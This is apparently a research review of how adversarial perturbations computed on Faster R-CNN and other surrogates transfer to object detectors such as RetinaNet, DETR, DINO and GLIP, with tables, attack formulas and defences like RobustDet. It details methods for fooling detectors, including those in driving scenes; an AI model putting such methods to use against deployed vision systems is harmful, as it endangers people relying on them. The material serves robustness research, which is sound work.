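Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN also harm other families of detectors, but the damage ranges from near-total failure to little more than the effect of random noise. The victim's backbone explains much of that range. The evidence comes mainly from five studies, none of which uses MI-FGSM. Four use PGD or similar steps without momentum, and the fifth uses an optimiser that averages past gradients differently from MI-FGSM. These studies can show which detectors are hard to attack with perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN, but not how much momentum would help.

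### Seven detectors attacked from one another

Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on seven detectors and tested each detector's perturbations on all seven. They used EBAD, an attack that Cai, Tan and Asif introduced in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023). EBAD takes PGD steps, without momentum, on a weighted sum of several surrogates' training losses, and adjusts the weights after testing the image on the victim detector. With a single surrogate, changing the weight rescales the gradient without changing its sign, so the attack reduces to ordinary PGD.

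The tests used 500 COCO images, ε = 10 and at most ten queries. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each attack removed. Its last column gives the effect of random noise with the same budget, measured separately on all 5,000 validation images. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR have a ResNet-50 backbone. GLIP has a Swin-T transformer backbone and was trained on text as well as images.

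| Victim | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | RetinaNet | FCOS | DETR | GLIP | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 6.0 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 3.8 | 7.6 | 43.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 19.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 27.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
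| FCOS | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| GLIP | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 3.3 |

Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN removed 19.1% of RetinaNet's mAP, slightly more than they removed from Faster R-CNN itself. The other five detectors attacked lost between 3.8% and 7.4% of theirs. Noise alone would cause much of that loss. DETR, for example, lost 7.4% to the attack and 5.5% to noise.

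Transfer often worked better in one direction than in the other. YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone lost 6.0% to perturbations from Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN lost 10.2% to those from YOLOv3. But Faster R-CNN is about twice as sensitive to noise. Subtracting the noise figures reduces the difference from 4.2 points to 1.2, although the two effects may not be additive. The contrast between direct and transferred attacks was greatest for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, which lost 43.4% when attacked directly and 4.4% on average when attacked through other detectors, the lowest transfer average in the table.

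The white-box results on the diagonal are surprisingly low. Nguyen's team also ran TOG, the sign attack by Chow and colleagues, with the same budget and number of iterations, and it removed 55.6% of the same Faster R-CNN's mAP. The gap may be due to the attack's goal. In Cai's experiments, EBAD is meant to make the detector assign a chosen class to one object per image, which would leave most of the other objects unaffected. The results also depend on the sample of images. EBAD removed 22.4% of Faster R-CNN's mAP on the full validation set and 17.4% on the 500 images, so gaps of a few points between detectors are weak evidence.

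Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the average change per pixel started near the limit of 10 and shrank to about 5 after several PGD iterations. In three of four tests, EBAD did less damage with ten queries than with one. Frequent reversals of direction would shrink the change per pixel in this way, and momentum reduces such reversals. Momentum might therefore have raised the transfer figures in the table, but the experiment doesn't include it.

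### Is Faster R-CNN harder to attack?

In white-box attacks, Faster R-CNN was slightly more robust than YOLOv3. Ten iterations of TOG removed 55.6% of Faster R-CNN's mAP and 60.2% of YOLOv3's. When the attack aimed to make objects vanish, the reductions were 30.8% and 39.2%. After a single iteration of the untargeted attack, however, Faster R-CNN lost more than YOLOv3, 16.9% compared with 14.8%. TOG does not use momentum, so these gaps reflect the detectors and their loss functions.

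Nguyen's group also cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. The suggested reason is that each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller area of the image than in YOLOv4, so a local change corrupts fewer features. This explanation applies better to stickers than to perturbations that cover the whole image.

Faster R-CNN was one of the easier targets for transferred perturbations, losing 10.0% on average to those from the other six detectors. RetinaNet lost 11.1%, DETR 7.9% and the Darknet YOLOv3 5.1%. Resistance to one kind of attack evidently predicts little about resistance to the other.

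#### More surrogates and newer victims

Combining Faster R-CNN with YOLOv3 made the attack transfer better. The team computed perturbations on both, adjusted the weights using RetinaNet's output, and tested the images on a wide range of detectors. They then added FCOS and SSD as surrogates:

| Victim | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
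| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

RTMDet and Grounding DINO are more recent detectors, and both lost less than a tenth of their mAP even when the attack used four surrogates. Nguyen and colleagues suggest new architectures and larger training sets as possible reasons. However, all four surrogates are older convolutional detectors, so the newer victims may resemble them less. With GLIP and YOLOv3 as surrogates instead, RTMDet-L still lost only 7.0%.

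An attacker who combines families also has to balance their losses. Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an unweighted sum mostly attacks YOLOv3. For N surrogates with losses L₁ to L_N, their remedy gives surrogate i the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j$$

which makes every weighted loss equal at the outset. With ε = 10 on VOC images, this raised the targeted success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1%, while YOLOv3's fell from 91.5% to 85.7%. Transfer to RetinaNet rose from 11.6% to 30.9% and transfer to DETR from 5.6% to 12.2%. Adjusting the weights with up to five queries to the victim brought these to 53.2% and 29.0%. DETR was the hardest of the five victims in each of these settings.

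The same imbalance would affect MI-FGSM, whose normalisation doesn't rebalance the terms of a summed loss, so the weighting has to come first.

### Backbone against detector design

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the backbone matters more for transfer than the design of the detector. They fine-tuned six detectors and five segmentation models on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and attacked each with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16. The attack had no momentum and maximised the sum of the classification and localisation losses. The table gives the mAP of the six detectors on 1,000 images:

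| Victim | Clean | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | RetinaNet, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 18.4 | 0.34 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 0.17 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
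| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 17.0 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 11.9 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 0.04 |

Swin-T and PVT are transformer backbones, while the ResNets are convolutional. Take the perturbations from Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. They removed 92% of the mAP of a RetinaNet with the same backbone, but only 47% of the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with Swin-T. Changing from a two-stage to a one-stage detector therefore protected the victim much less than changing its backbone. The other three ResNet surrogates gave the same pattern:

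| Surrogate | New design, same backbone | Same design, other ResNet | Same design, transformer backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 92% | 81% | 48% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 97% | 91% | 70% |

The percentages are shares of clean mAP removed. RetinaNet was also the better surrogate at every step, so Faster R-CNN is an odd default surrogate for transfer attacks. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet left the matching Faster R-CNN at 0.34%, close to the 0.18% from a direct attack.

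#### Why a shared backbone is sometimes not enough

Nguyen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a shared backbone does not ensure transfer. In their table, perturbations from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN removed only 6.6% from FCOS and 7.4% from DETR, which both use ResNet-50. Across the four ResNet-50 victims, surrogates with the same backbone removed 9.9% on average, and the other surrogates removed 7.9%. For DETR alone, sharing the backbone made no difference.

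The two studies agree on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, the pair they both tested. With ResNet-50, these detectors give the two largest transfer figures in Nguyen's table, 19.1% and 14.0%. The poor transfers involve FCOS and DETR, which Chen, Monteuuis and Petit did not test. Unlike FCOS and DETR, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet adjust anchors, and this difference may lead training to shape the backbone differently. A shared backbone could then help transfer greatly between similar detectors but only a little between dissimilar ones.

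The attacks also differ in strength. The driving-scene attack removed over 99% of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's mAP, whereas EBAD removed 17%. A perturbation that barely harms its own surrogate has little damage to transfer. Still, a weak attack can transfer well to a similar model. In the driving study, PGD at ε = 2 removed 16% of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's mAP, and the same images removed 14% of the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone and a very similar design.

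The backbones in the driving study may also share more than an architecture. Detectors usually start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. If Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet started from the same weights, many of their features may have remained similar after fine-tuning. Using the same backbone architecture does not always make an attack transfer, since TOG images generated on a VGG16 Faster R-CNN barely affected an SSD that also uses VGG16.

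An experiment to separate these explanations would train Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR on the same images, each with ResNet-50, VGG16 and Swin-T. Each combination would need runs from both shared and separately trained backbone weights to distinguish the effect of similar architecture from that of similar weights. The attack would have to bring each surrogate's own mAP close to zero, and a noise baseline would show the effect of random perturbations of the same size. Running the attack on every combination with μ = 0 and μ = 1 would show whether momentum improves transfer between backbones or mainly helps where transfer is already good.

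### From convolutional to transformer detectors

In an older experiment, attacks made on Faster R-CNN transferred substantially to a transformer detector. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LGP, an attack that works on any detector's raw predictions, so it needs no RPN or anchors. For each object it selects ten predictions, five for their overlap with the object and five for their scores. It then tries to resize these boxes, move them off the object and label them as background.

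LGP takes 50 steps with Adamax, an optimiser that keeps a decaying average of past gradients and divides it by a measure of their recent size. It therefore has momentum of a kind, but without MI-FGSM's normalisation or sign, and the study includes no run with the averaging switched off. These are the COCO results for Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector TOOD and Deformable DETR, all with ResNet-50:

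| Attack computed on | Faster R-CNN | TOOD | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.5% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| TOOD | 17.8% | 5.9% | 24.1% |
| Deformable DETR, as printed | 12.3% | 39.4% | 38.6% |

The values in the last row are probably in the wrong order. As printed, perturbations from Deformable DETR harmed Faster R-CNN far more than Deformable DETR itself. Elsewhere the paper gives 12.3% as the result of attacking Deformable DETR directly, which suggests that this value belongs in the last column. If so, perturbations from Deformable DETR removed about a quarter of each convolutional detector's mAP, while those from Faster R-CNN removed 57% of Deformable DETR's.

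The paper takes the gap between convolutional and transformer detectors as a sign that the two types make decisions very differently. All three detectors share a backbone design, so the backbone can't explain the asymmetry. But an attack that fails to transfer from Deformable DETR may also have exploited something specific to that detector's later layers, much as attacks on RPN scores failed to transfer to other detectors.

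In a separate test, Li, Xu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and tested the resulting images on four other convolutional detectors. DAG, which has no momentum, was more effective than LGP against three of the four. On the one-stage detector GFL, for example, mAP fell from 59.0% to 32.7% with DAG and to 34.2% with LGP. Momentum evidently gave LGP no decisive advantage, though the two attacks also use different losses.

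The larger improvement came from combining perturbations computed on three versions of Faster R-CNN, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 backbones. GFL then fell to 15.6%, and DetectoRS, another victim, fell from 30.5% under the single-surrogate attack to 17.5%. The two added backbones are the ones the four victims use. This suggests that the backbone matters but doesn't isolate its effect, because the combined perturbation may also be larger.

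#### Why older attacks do less damage

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks such as DAG and TOG transfer poorly to transformer detectors because the attacks were built to disturb proposals, anchors or objectness scores, which these detectors lack. DETR, for example, has no dense set of candidate boxes to corrupt.

They list results for older surrogate-based attacks with a budget of about 16, taken from the paper on AFOG, a 2025 attack on transformer detectors. The victims are DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and DINO, a later detector in the DETR family, with a Swin-L backbone:

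| Attack | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 56.8% |
| DAG | 28.6% | 50.7% |
| UEA | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Attack on RPN outputs (2018) | 24.7% | 49.5% |
| Relevance attack | 27.2% | 47.2% |

These attacks removed 32% to 41% of DETR's mAP but 11% to 17% of DINO's. Neither detector has an RPN, so the lack of proposals and anchors can't explain the difference. DETR has a convolutional backbone, like the usual surrogates, while DINO uses a transformer backbone, Swin-L. The pattern matches the driving-scene results, although DINO is also newer and more accurate.

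None of the four attacks in the table normally uses momentum. MI-FGSM might transfer better, but it would still follow the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If following that gradient mainly disturbs features the victim model doesn't share, using momentum to take steadier steps in the same direction may achieve little.

### Attacking the encoder's attention

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked transformer detectors directly and reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%. Their target was the encoder, the part of the transformer that refines the backbone's features before the decoder reads them. Each position on the feature map collects information from the others, weighted by

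$$A = \operatorname{softmax}(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Q and K are matrices computed from the features and d is the length of the vectors they contain. Row t of A shows how much position t draws on every other position, and the entries of each row add up to 1.

The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and finds the positions inside detected boxes. It chooses a corrupted version Z* of their rows in Z, then changes the image to make the actual rows approach it:

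$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \text{average over } t, s \text{ of } \left(Z_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^*_{ts}\right)^2$$

The simplest target, dispersion, sets every entry of Z* to zero, so that an object's position gives equal weight to every part of the image. Re-ranking reverses the order of the weights, permutation shuffles them, and peak suppression moves the highest weight to the position that had the lowest. The optimiser is PGD with a random start, ten steps of size 2 and ε = 8. It has no momentum term and does not use the detector's boxes or labels after the first pass.

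| Victim | No attack | Random perturbation | AFOG, same budget and steps | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 39.9% | 4.1% | 0.97% | 1.28% | 2.48% | 2.58% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 56.2% | 7.3% | 4.73% | 1.44% | 1.59% | 9.22% |

AFOG raises the detection loss and weights the perturbation towards vulnerable regions of the image. On DINO, only permutation did less damage than AFOG. Unlike in DETR, each position in DINO attends to only a few sampled points, but AFOG can corrupt the attention weights in the same way.

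These results also show that EBAD is a poor way of attacking DETR. In Nguyen's table, DETR lost only 8.0% to a white-box EBAD attack and seemed robust, but the attention attack removed 97.7% with a smaller budget.

The attack's strength depends heavily on where it applies its loss. Applying it to the weights A instead of the scores Z left DETR's mAP at 7.96% under dispersion, because the softmax shrinks the gradients that reach the image. Attacking the last of the six encoder layers gave the lowest mAP, and attacking the third gave the highest, 7.36%. Attacking all six together gave 1.03%, no better than attacking the last alone.

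The paper concludes that the weakness lies in attention itself, but the perturbation passes through the backbone in every case and may damage its features on the way. Even attacking the first encoder layer, which reads the backbone's features directly, reduced mAP to only 3.60%. Applying a loss like TransRPN's to DETR's backbone would show whether the same perturbation budget does as much harm without targeting attention.

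Dispersion perturbations computed on DETR lowered a DINO detector's score from 49.2% to 12.19%, and those computed on that DINO detector lowered DETR's score from 42.1% to 12.35%. AFOG perturbations lowered the scores to 17.81% and 13.20%, respectively. Both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, so shared features could account for much of the transfer between the two kinds of attention. The team didn't test the images on Faster R-CNN, but they cite other researchers' finding that adversarial examples transfer readily between DETR variants but far less well to Faster R-CNN.

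Momentum could lower DETR's white-box mAP by less than one point. In the transfer results, it could lower mAP by up to about 12 points, so comparing μ = 0 with μ = 1 would be more informative there.

### A hardened Faster R-CNN

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also used RobustDet, an alternative to adversarial training, to harden a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. RobustDet replaces each convolution kernel with a weighted sum of several kernels. A small additional network estimates whether the image is clean or attacked and sets the weights so that the detector can process the two differently.

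They attacked the ordinary and the hardened detector with the same 40-step PGD, again without momentum:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 30.2% | 0.18% |
| Hardened Faster R-CNN | 19.8% | 6.2% |

Hardening lowered clean accuracy by a third, and the attack still reduced the remaining accuracy by 69%. According to the paper, different training settings might improve both scores.

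Their own defence tries to detect attacks without changing the detector. It runs Faster R-CNN alongside Mask R-CNN and compares their detections. Even when a perturbation transfers between the two, it tends to create different false objects in each, and the best pairs flagged 99.9% of attacked images. An attacker who knows about the defence can attack both models and reward similar outputs. In one test on a different pair, this raised the agreement score from 0.34 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images. Both models stayed below 3% mAP.

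A momentum attack on the hardened detector would be worth running. PGD leaves 6.2% there instead of 0.18%, so a stronger attack has room to show an advantage. Momentum also roughly doubled the low transfer rates on hardened classifiers. A similar gain on a hardened Faster R-CNN would also depend on the surrogate, and an ordinary ResNet-50 detector would be the natural first choice.
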